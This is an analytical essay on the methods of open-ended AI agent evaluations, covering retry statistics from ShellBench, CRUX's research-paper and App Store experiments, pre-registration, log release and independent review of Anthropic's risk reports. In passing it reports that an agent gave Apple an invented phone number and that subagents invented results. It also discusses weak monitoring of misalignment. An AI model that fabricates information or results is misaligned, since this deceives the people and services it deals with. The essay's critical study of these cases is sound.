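*ShellBench*, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. One task is to choose a restaurant for a group from conflicting emails and listings. In November 2026, Koc, Washikar and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each task with every combination of model, scaffold and reasoning level. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score.

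| | GPT-6 Astra | If all attempts were independent and equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts passed | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one pass in three attempts | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three passes in three attempts | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra passes some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so its results are more uneven across tasks than independence predicts. A hypothetical agent that passed half the tasks every time and each of the others a quarter of the time would also average 62.5%. It would pass 79% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 51% all three times, which is close to Astra's record. The formula for *k* attempts still works for a single task, but evaluators who put an average success rate into it will overestimate the benefit of retrying.

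The same figures show how much a repeat is worth. After Astra passes a task once, another attempt at that task passes about 86% of the time. After it fails once, another attempt passes only about 23% of the time. The gap between the two, 0.63, is the correlation between attempts. By a standard formula, three attempts at one task carry as much information about the agent's general success rate as

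3 / (1 + 2 × 0.63) ≈ 1.3

attempts at different tasks. If long tasks behaved in the same way, a programme with money for six runs would get the equivalent of 2.7 independent runs from two questions tried three times each, and six from six different questions.

Long tasks may not behave like this. A typical ShellBench run takes a minute or two, and an agent working for six days has many more chances to go wrong by accident. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, marked each run only once, and Koc (2026) warns in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that it may have caused some of the inconsistency. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions marked repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail. Astra is therefore probably somewhat more consistent than the table suggests.

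Kirgis and colleagues count five runs in the research experiment: two pilots, two main runs and one rerun with another model. If these were five independent failures, the upper bound on the success rate would be 45%. But the runs covered only two questions, and treating them as two failures raises the bound to 78%. The experts' detailed criticisms are much stronger evidence that the agents were far from success than either bound is.

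Marking the same paper several times does not replace repeating the task. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that in *Into the Unknown*, the test that produced 135 AI-written follow-up papers, the judge marked every paper four times. This reduces the effect of erratic marking, but each agent attempted each of the 15 tasks only once. Every agent failed all 15, which puts the upper bound on each agent's success rate at 18% for tasks and marking of this kind. Pooling all nine agents would lower the bound to about 2%, but that would be misleading because the agents shared the same tasks and strict marking scheme.

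### Did the model fail, or the setup?

A failed run is a failure of the model, scaffold, instructions and budget together. Chen and colleagues observe that it has become harder to attribute better or worse performance to particular components of an agent. CRUX had to try to separate the model's contribution because its claim concerned what frontier models could do rather than one configuration of OpenClaw.

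The pilots used the same two research questions and the same model as the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8, but without reasoning. The agents skimmed the literature and returned incomprehensible papers within a few days. The team thought these papers were too weak to be worth the original authors' time. For the main runs, it raised reasoning to "extra-high", one setting below the maximum, at which agents had often timed out. The literature reviews improved enough to impress both experts, but the main failures remained.

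Kirgis and colleagues plausibly credit the improvement to reasoning, but they had also revised the scaffold after reading the pilots' logs, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. ShellBench does isolate it, because its agents attempted the same tasks in the same scaffolds at three reasoning levels. Between the lowest and highest levels, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14.7 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.2 gained 2.9, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. Using one reasoning level for every model would therefore handicap some models much more than others.

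CRUX's pilot agents had settled on an approach too early, so the team changed the scaffold to tell the next agents not to start writing for 48 hours. The Personas agent still stopped exploring after five hours. When a fault returns after evaluators write a rule against it, the model becomes a more likely cause. However, a subagent could lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient, so the rule still relied on the kind of judgement that had failed in the pilots. A fixed waiting period would have been a stricter test.

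When Claude Fable 5 tried and failed to repair the scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues noticed that it repeated one of the faults it was supposed to correct by giving too much weight to a single example. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's abilities in AI research may have covered such work, so this failure isn't good evidence that the scaffold couldn't be improved. An experienced human engineer or an unrestricted model might have done better.

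The session resets, 14 in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, may also have caused failures. The TabPFN paper got a lower overall grade than the Personas paper, 1 against 2, but its question may have been harder. The rerun gives better evidence that the resets did little harm, because the same failures appeared in a scaffold without the bug.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

CRUX repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. It kept the same time limit, API budget, and nearly all of the instructions.

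| | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Negative | Negative |
| Experiments | Too small to support the conclusions | Too small to support the conclusions |
| Data | Mostly artificial changes | Included a dataset with a real change |
| API budget | 59% unspent | All spent |
| Time left | About two hours | Nearly 100 hours |
| Presentation | Over the page limit and hard to read | Badly formatted figures and no appendices |
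| Resets from the OpenClaw bug | 14 | None |

Like the first agent, GPT-5.6 Sol made no original contribution, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. It also shared some of the first agent's good behavior, registering its hypotheses in advance and reporting a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. These similarities make it unlikely that the OpenClaw bug, or some peculiarity of Claude, was the main reason for the first agent's failure.

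Kirgis and colleagues say that the rerun reproduced nearly all of their failure modes, but some of these cover different behavior in the two runs. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out, yet both count as poor awareness of resources. Both runs' experiments were also too small, for partly different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and had little left to test its chosen one properly, while Opus 4.8 could have paid for larger experiments but didn't run them. A bigger budget might therefore have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not Opus 4.8.

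The rerun also can't rule out faults that the two setups shared. Both agents had to write a paper, whether or not they had found anything worth publishing, and neither scaffold was built for research, unlike the multi-agent system that did much better at rediscovering published findings. The team also spent less time refining the Codex setup than the OpenClaw one. The rerun covered only the TabPFN question, so the Personas result hasn't been checked with a second model.

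Before the experiment, CRUX asked its twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Eight answered "maybe", three "yes" and one "no". The rerun is a reason to think a stronger scaffold is less likely to help than those answers suggested, but one run in a second general-purpose scaffold isn't conclusive.

CRUX changed both the model and the scaffold for its rerun, so a success would have been hard to attribute to either one. Koc and colleagues avoided this by running nearly every combination of 12 models and five scaffolds. Across the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold for 0.4%. Most of the rest came from particular pairings of model and scaffold and from chance. Among the five best models, which are closer in ability, the choice of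 scaffold accounted for 16.5%.

Some of the effects within those averages are large. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average in Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average there. A scaffold can also change a single behavior that determines whether an attempt passes. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex but only one of nine in OpenClaw, so someone who had tested it only in Codex would have attributed the failures to the model.

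Koc and colleagues include several maintainers of OpenClaw, which finished first among the scaffolds by a hundredth of a point. That margin is meaningless, and the finding that scaffolds matter little on average doesn't particularly favour OpenClaw. The larger doubt is whether results from ShellBench's short tasks apply to CRUX's longer ones. ShellBench would never reveal a fault that appears only after two days, such as an agent losing track of its instructions.

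CRUX could test the scaffold's effect without using 12 models and five scaffolds, by rerunning Opus 4.8 on the TabPFN question in Anthropic's own Claude Code. This would change only the scaffold and cost at most another $3,000 in API calls, plus GPU time. The team plans follow-ups with newer models and better scaffolds, but if it changes both at once and the agents succeed, it won't know which change was responsible.

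A separate group with its own setup can remove doubts that a rerun by the original team can't. For example, Owen and Bye also got poor results when they tested whether agents could invent a training method. Their task was less open than CRUX's because it had a measurable target, but a mistake in CRUX's instructions can't explain their results.

### What the collaborators expected

Evaluators' expectations can also distort a result by influencing which questions they choose, when they stop and how they interpret the logs. CRUX collected forecasts from twelve collaborators before sharing any results with them. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold and had to base their answers on what agents could do in June 2026.

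| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a paper worth at least a weak accept | Experts rejected both papers |
| Median 60% chance of a more moderate success | Debatable |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Both agents dropped ideas after inadequate tests |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | The agents fixed every technical fault except the OpenClaw bug |
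| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting | Log readers found none |
| 6 of 11 expected invented results | Subagents produced some, which the main agent caught |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting errors | Both papers broke the page limit |
| 6 of 12 expected the agent's own review to be more lenient than the experts' | It was slightly more lenient |

The collaborators correctly predicted that the agents would lack judgement, but they underestimated the agents' engineering skill and honesty. The positive findings are more credible because the collaborators did not expect them.

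The forecasts also varied widely around the median. Two people gave the agents a 10% chance or less of producing an acceptable paper, while one gave them 95%. The survey shows that the rejections weren't obvious in advance to people who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, though they might seem so to a reader who sees only the outcome.

The forecast of moderate success was hard to score because the survey defined the term vaguely. Moderate success meant that the agents answered the research question in a novel and defensible way, or in a way that impressed the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. The experts were impressed by the literature reviews and interested in a few minor findings, but the agents hadn't substantively answered either research question. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters could therefore claim to have been right. CRUX could have avoided this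 by having the original authors answer the survey's question, yes or no, when they graded the papers.

Half of the forecasters had a tie to the experiment because they worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to conceive it. CRUX withheld the research questions from the forecasters, but David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris must have already known the Personas question, since they were among the authors responsible for it. Nobody on the core team is listed as a forecaster, so there is no record of what the people with the most influence over the design expected.

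### The core team's scepticism

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself until it becomes a runaway superintelligence. They accept that this view could affect how they design and interpret an evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team add that they think rapid progress on narrow, checkable tasks won't lead to explosive progress overall.

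Other people who follow the field closely disagree. In November 2026, after METR reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, many observers sharply shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster, now treated an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 as his baseline, though Mowshowitz thought the reaction to the report had gone too far. CRUX's finding therefore supports one side of an ongoing dispute, and people on that side produced it.

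This is less worrying because the team took several steps to help the agents succeed. It ran pilots, added instructions to correct the faults they revealed, provided more money than the Claude agents used, and extended the deadline. It also left the grading to the original papers' authors. Its choice of questions is more open to the charge of bias, because the team decided how open-ended a question had to be. A less sceptical team might have picked more incremental research and found the agents more useful.

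A declaration only shows readers where to look for a slant. It doesn't correct any slant or let them calculate how much to discount the result.

### Forecasts, registered plans and opponents

Evaluators have three stronger safeguards, and each prevents a different error.

| Safeguard | Error it prevents | Error it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Advance forecasts | Deciding afterwards that the result was obvious or surprising | A design that favours one outcome |
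| Pre-registration | Choosing runs, measures or stopping points after seeing the results | A biased plan that evaluators follow faithfully |
| Adversarial collaboration | A design or interpretation that suits only one side | A mistake that both sides make |

Pre-registration means recording the plan before the results come in. In October 2026, Fujimura pre-registered the study of agents that chose their own research questions. The plan fixed the models and time limits, and it recorded a digital fingerprint of every file in the system so that any later change could be detected. It called for five runs after a pilot and required every run that started to be reported. Kirgis and colleagues documented their decisions carefully but do not describe a registered plan.

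Fujimura changed the plan partway through. After three results were in, the study began counting the pilot as one of the five planned runs and dropped the last one. Later, after seeing AI reviews of the papers' plain-text versions, Fujimura switched the main result from those reviews to reviews of the PDFs.

Because Fujimura disclosed both changes, readers can check whether they raised the system's scores. Counting the pilot seems to have lowered them. One AI reviewer gave the five papers an average of 5.4 out of 10, which would have been 5.5 without the pilot's paper. The other reviewer's average was 4.1, and would have been 4.25. The switch to PDFs made no difference to the first reviewer's average, and the second reviewed only the PDFs. Nobody can know how the cancelled run would have turned out.

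The study also includes a small example of an error caught by checking a draft against the plan. In one run, the agent was testing whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. It had defined in advance what would count as an improvement and planned a control with the satellite data shuffled. The shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the abstract of the first draft still reported an improvement. An AI reviewer compared the draft with the plan and objected. The final paper concluded that the agent had not established any improvement from the satellite data.

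A frozen plan suits Fujimura's aim of showing what one system does every time. It is harder to follow when measuring best-case performance, because evaluators then want to fix whatever holds the agent back. CRUX couldn't have foreseen the OpenClaw bug, and leaving it unfixed to follow a plan would have ruined the runs. As a compromise, evaluators can change the setup freely during the pilots, freeze it before the main runs, and register which exceptions they will allow. CRUX could have listed repairs to crashed software as an exception and stated in advance when it would grant more time.

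A sceptical team could still choose questions that agents are bad at, even if it collects forecasts and registers its plan. To prevent this, the team needs someone who expects the agents to succeed and can influence the design. CRUX's collaborators held varied views, and the published paper includes their disagreement over how to interpret the logs. But most of them joined after others had conceived the project, and seven of the twelve forecasters gave the agents a 30% chance or less. The core team has invited adversarial collaborations for its follow-up studies.

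Such a collaboration could begin with two forecasts. Suppose a sceptic gives an agent a 10% chance of an acceptable paper on each question and an optimist gives it 60%. Each picks half of the questions and gets the same number of hours to improve the scaffold. If the questions are independent, every rejection favours the sceptic's forecast by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 to 1. Two rejections, as in the research experiment, favour it by about 5 to 1, which could reasonably leave a confident optimist unconvinced. Four would favour it by about 26 to 1 and six by about 130 to 1. A single acceptance would favour the optimist's forecast by 6 to 1, more than cancelling two rejections. Four to six questions would therefore be enough to change one person's view substantially, provided both had agreed beforehand on who would grade the papers.

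## Publishing the result and letting others check it

Outsiders usually can't repeat an open-world evaluation, so they have to judge it by what the evaluators publish. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the construct, interventions, logs and cost. Readers also need to know how many attempts there were, what instructions the agent had, and who paid for the work.

### What a report should contain

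The table uses CRUX's research experiment as a test case.

| What readers need | Why they need it | What CRUX published |
|---|---|---|
| Construct and success criterion | To see what a success or failure would mean | The claim under test and the grading form |
| Model, scaffold and dates | Both can change within weeks | Models, reasoning levels and a description of the scaffolds |
| Instructions | A failure may come from an unclear rule | Both research questions in full and a summary of the main rules |
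| Budget and spending | More money might have changed the result | Timelines of time, API spending and computing for the main runs |
| Every run, including pilots | To rule out a lucky or unlucky selection | Five runs, with others mentioned in passing |
| Interventions | To separate the agent's work from people's | Three, with the reasons |
| Grades | To check the verdict against the criticisms | Both experts' reviews in full |
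| Logs | To check the account of what happened | Detailed logs for one of the two questions |
| Funding and interests | To know where to look for bias | Funders, each author's role and the core team's declared views |

CRUX does well on most of these, but its count of runs is incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues mention an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex and some dry runs that timed out at the highest reasoning level, and neither seems to be among the five runs they count. Including them would probably not change the conclusion, but readers can't estimate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. A list of every run that started, with its date, settings and reason for ending, would fix this and take up less than a page.

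Describing a scaffold in prose can also leave readers unsure what the evaluators changed. In the essay on the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues write that they kept OpenClaw's default setup except for changing the prompt and giving the agent deeper access to the computer. A footnote discloses another change, a subagent that checked the agent's work and woke it every five minutes. The main text of the paper mentions the shorter interval but describes the subagent only in an appendix. That change caused most of the experiment's cost, so anyone who relied on the main text of the essay would misjudge what an ordinary user would pay. Publishing the configuration files would avoid the problem.

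The summary needs particular care because many people read nothing else. The paper's abstract mentions only one avoidable intervention, whereas the essay's summary reports two errors, the lost credentials and the invented phone number. The essay's version is better because giving Apple false information matters at least as much as asking for unnecessary help.

Evaluators should also disclose how they used AI in their own work. Kirgis and colleagues used it for copyediting, formatting, coding and log analysis. The log analysis matters most to readers, since a mistake there could change the findings.

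### Repeating a run and rechecking the analysis

Releasing logs doesn't make a run repeatable, because websites, models and the solutions available online all change. Even under identical conditions, a second agent could make different choices. Kapoor and colleagues accept that runs are hard to reproduce, but argue that logs provide "replicability", meaning that outsiders can verify the analysis and add their own. Many scientists use "reproduce" and "replicate" the other way round, so "repeating a run" and "rechecking its analysis" are clearer terms.

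An outsider could use the App Store logs to check whether the agent began saving money without being prompted, or to look for the cause of the scaffold's crash. The logs can't show how often the agent would succeed, or whether Apple would approve the same app today.

Research tasks allow another check. The agents in the research experiment wrote code to regenerate their results, so anyone with enough computing power could run it and compare the numbers with those in the paper, without needing the original agent or the web as it was during the run. The Personas experiments used versions of Qwen and Llama, open-weight models that other researchers can run. But matching numbers would show only that the agent had reported its experiments accurately. The experiments could still be badly chosen, which was the expert's main complaint.

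Few people will search a log of millions of tokens to check one sentence in a report. Evaluators can make checking much easier by giving the time and log position of the evidence for each important claim. A sceptic could then check a claim in minutes and have more time to look for things the evaluators missed.

### How outsiders qualified the claims about vinext

Outside checking can change what a result means even when the original numbers are correct. One example is vinext, Cloudflare's AI-assisted rewrite of Next.js. It covered 94% of the original for about $1,100 and reportedly built websites 4.4 times as fast, with code bundles 57% smaller.

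Kapoor and colleagues cite a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, as the source for later criticisms of vinext's security and its reliance on existing software. An established tool called Vite and one of its plugins supplied many of vinext's functions, and Next.js came with tests that specified what the new version had to do.

This reliance doesn't contradict the $1,100 figure, but it limits what anyone can predict from it. A company whose software has no good tests shouldn't expect a similar rewrite for a similar price.

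Programmers can examine released code for security flaws, but the code doesn't show how much the engineer guided Claude. Kapoor and colleagues describe the human role only as "collaborative". An outsider would need the log and a record of interventions to find out whether the engineer mostly approved Claude's work or solved the hard problems.

### What CRUX withheld and what readers asked for

CRUX released the full logs of the App Store experiment. For the research experiment, it published the expert reviews, the survey responses, and the agents' repositories and logs. However, Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public. They could release that material for the Personas question because the Personas paper had come out after the experiment.

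The exception covers a large part of the evidence. The TabPFN run received the lower grade and is the clearest case of an agent failing to start again. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol used the same question, so its detailed logs are presumably unavailable too. Readers can see Viet Nguyen's complaint that the agent's alarm nearly duplicated published methods, but they can't judge whether it was fair without the agent's paper, which they can't read.

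Withholding the material was still reasonable. Both experts had noticed that the agents' early ideas resembled their own, so the logs might have revealed parts of an unpublished study. But CRUX published the TabPFN question and Nguyen's review, which names several signals the agent tried and confirms they don't work. Future agents with web access could use these as hints, so the question is no longer a clean test even with the logs withheld. CRUX could commit to releasing the remaining files when the original paper appears, since the reason for withholding them will no longer apply.

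One reader who commented on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* wanted more than the logs. They asked for the complete scaffold, including the instructions for planning, exploration, review and completion, which they said they hadn't been able to find. They argued that decisions such as when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

Readers could also use the exact instructions to judge CRUX's finding that the agents ignored them. A subagent could waive the minimum exploration period. If the instructions presented this exception prominently, stopping early might have been a poor decision within the rules, but the case that the agents ignored the rule would be stronger if the exception was presented as rare.

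### Secrets and personal data

Logs can contain passwords, private emails and the names of people who never agreed to take part. CRUX's agents used email and code-hosting accounts, and the App Store agent also had access to an Apple developer account. In one of the research runs, the agent saved an access token in its code repository, and CRUX planned to release this kind of repository. Evaluators should revoke such a token before they publish anything, because a repository normally keeps its earlier versions even after the token is deleted from the latest one. They also have to inspect screenshots, since an ordinary text search won't find a password in an image.

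Careless redaction can remove evidence as well as secrets. If evaluators replace every credential with "removed", readers can't tell whether the agent used the same key twice or found a new one. That distinction matters in the App Store experiment, where the agent recovered by finding a key it already had. Labels such as "key A" and "password B" would hide the secrets while still letting readers tell the credentials apart.

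An automatic filter that deleted all phone numbers would remove the number the agent invented, which is the best evidence of its most worrying act. CRUX could safely leave that number in because it came from a range reserved for fiction. A person therefore needs to check what the filter removes, at least in the passages that support the main findings.

### Reviewers who can see private evidence

When evaluators can't publish important evidence, they can show it to an independent reviewer. Anthropic did this for its August 2026 risk report, in which it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

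METR agreed that the risk was low, but its best guess was that the models' limited abilities were the main reason. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

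Readers still have to trust METR's description of examples they can't see. A reviewer can make this easier by explaining what it saw. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it listed public and non-public evidence separately. The report changed during that review, so METR assessed the versions of 11 February and 3 March and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It also promised an update if changes in Anthropic's final public version affected its opinion.

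Readers also need to know whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. For its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR acknowledged that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

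Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to test the most important steps in the argument.

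CRUX could ask someone outside the project to read the TabPFN logs confidentially and publish a short account of whether the logs support the findings.

### Warning Apple

Kapoor and colleagues wrote to Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing the App Store experiment, because a spammer could set up the agent once and then use it for thousands of submissions. They don't report a reply, and Apple doesn't seem to have responded publicly, so it isn't known whether the warning changed anything.

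Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it. CRUX gave Apple only four weeks, but it hadn't found a flaw that Apple could simply repair. Apple's reviewers had approved a working app, and the concern was how many more might follow. Apple could use the time to look for similar submissions and start planning, though it probably couldn't redesign its review process in a month.

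Publishing the logs also carried a risk, since they contain a worked example that spammers could copy. This probably helps spammers only a little, because OpenClaw was already popular and easy to obtain, and setting it up cost too little to deter bulk submission.

This reasoning wouldn't hold for a task where finding the method is the hard part. If an agent discovered a way to break into a payment system, its log could save criminals months of work. Evaluators should withhold the method until the company has fixed the problem, while publishing enough to establish that the agent succeeded.

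Some details are most useful if the company receives them first. For example, Apple could easily reject phone numbers reserved for fiction, and might catch some careless agents that way. But once the weakness is public, spammers can avoid the filter by using a number that looks real. A private notice could also include corrections of anything false the agent entered, and the app's name and submission time so that Apple could examine its own records.

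Other companies may need the same warning. In the essay, Kapoor and colleagues name Google as another operator that might have to change its policies, but they mention notifying only Apple. Sending Google the notice too would have taken little effort. The case for telling Google was weaker because CRUX hadn't tested its store, but the risk of bulk submissions was similar.

### Shared reporting formats

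If every programme reports its results differently, readers will struggle to compare them or notice what is missing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format and a public database for evaluation results. It cites the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, whose score on the MMLU benchmark was reported as 63.7 in one place and 48.8 in another because the testers used different evaluation software.

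Missing details are common. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers disclosed the serving platform only 2% of the time and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than a quarter of the time. The new format accepts incomplete records but makes the gaps visible.

Two of its other features would suit open-world evaluations. Each record states whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test, which would distinguish Project Vend from CRUX. Contributors also can't overwrite an accepted record and have to add a correction or retraction instead, so a later qualification like those about vinext could appear without erasing the original claim.

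The format is less suitable for written findings. It records results as scores, which can be yes-or-no answers or ordered grades. CRUX could record the App Store result as "published" and the research grades as "reject" and "strong reject". It could also attach the agents' messages and tool calls. But the format has no standard place for an expert's reasoning or a record of interventions, so these would probably go in a general field for additional details. If every team filled in that field differently, comparing interventions would be as hard as before. IBM Research also notes that the format only partly supports human-preference judgements and tests with several agents, which would limit its use for AI Village.

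Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format* describes a log file with one line identifying the session and scaffold, followed by a line for each message. Hugging Face's website can display these files, and it accepts logs from Claude Code and Codex without conversion. Readers wouldn't need to install special software, but they would get no help deciding which passages matter.

For qualitative results, the table in Kapoor and colleagues' survey of ten evaluations is a better starting point than a database of scores. It lists each evaluation's length, human role and cost, and describes what the agent could and couldn't do. CRUX planned to keep a similar list on its website and update it as new evaluations appeared. The list would be much more useful for checking claims if it also included the model version, the number of runs and a link to the logs.
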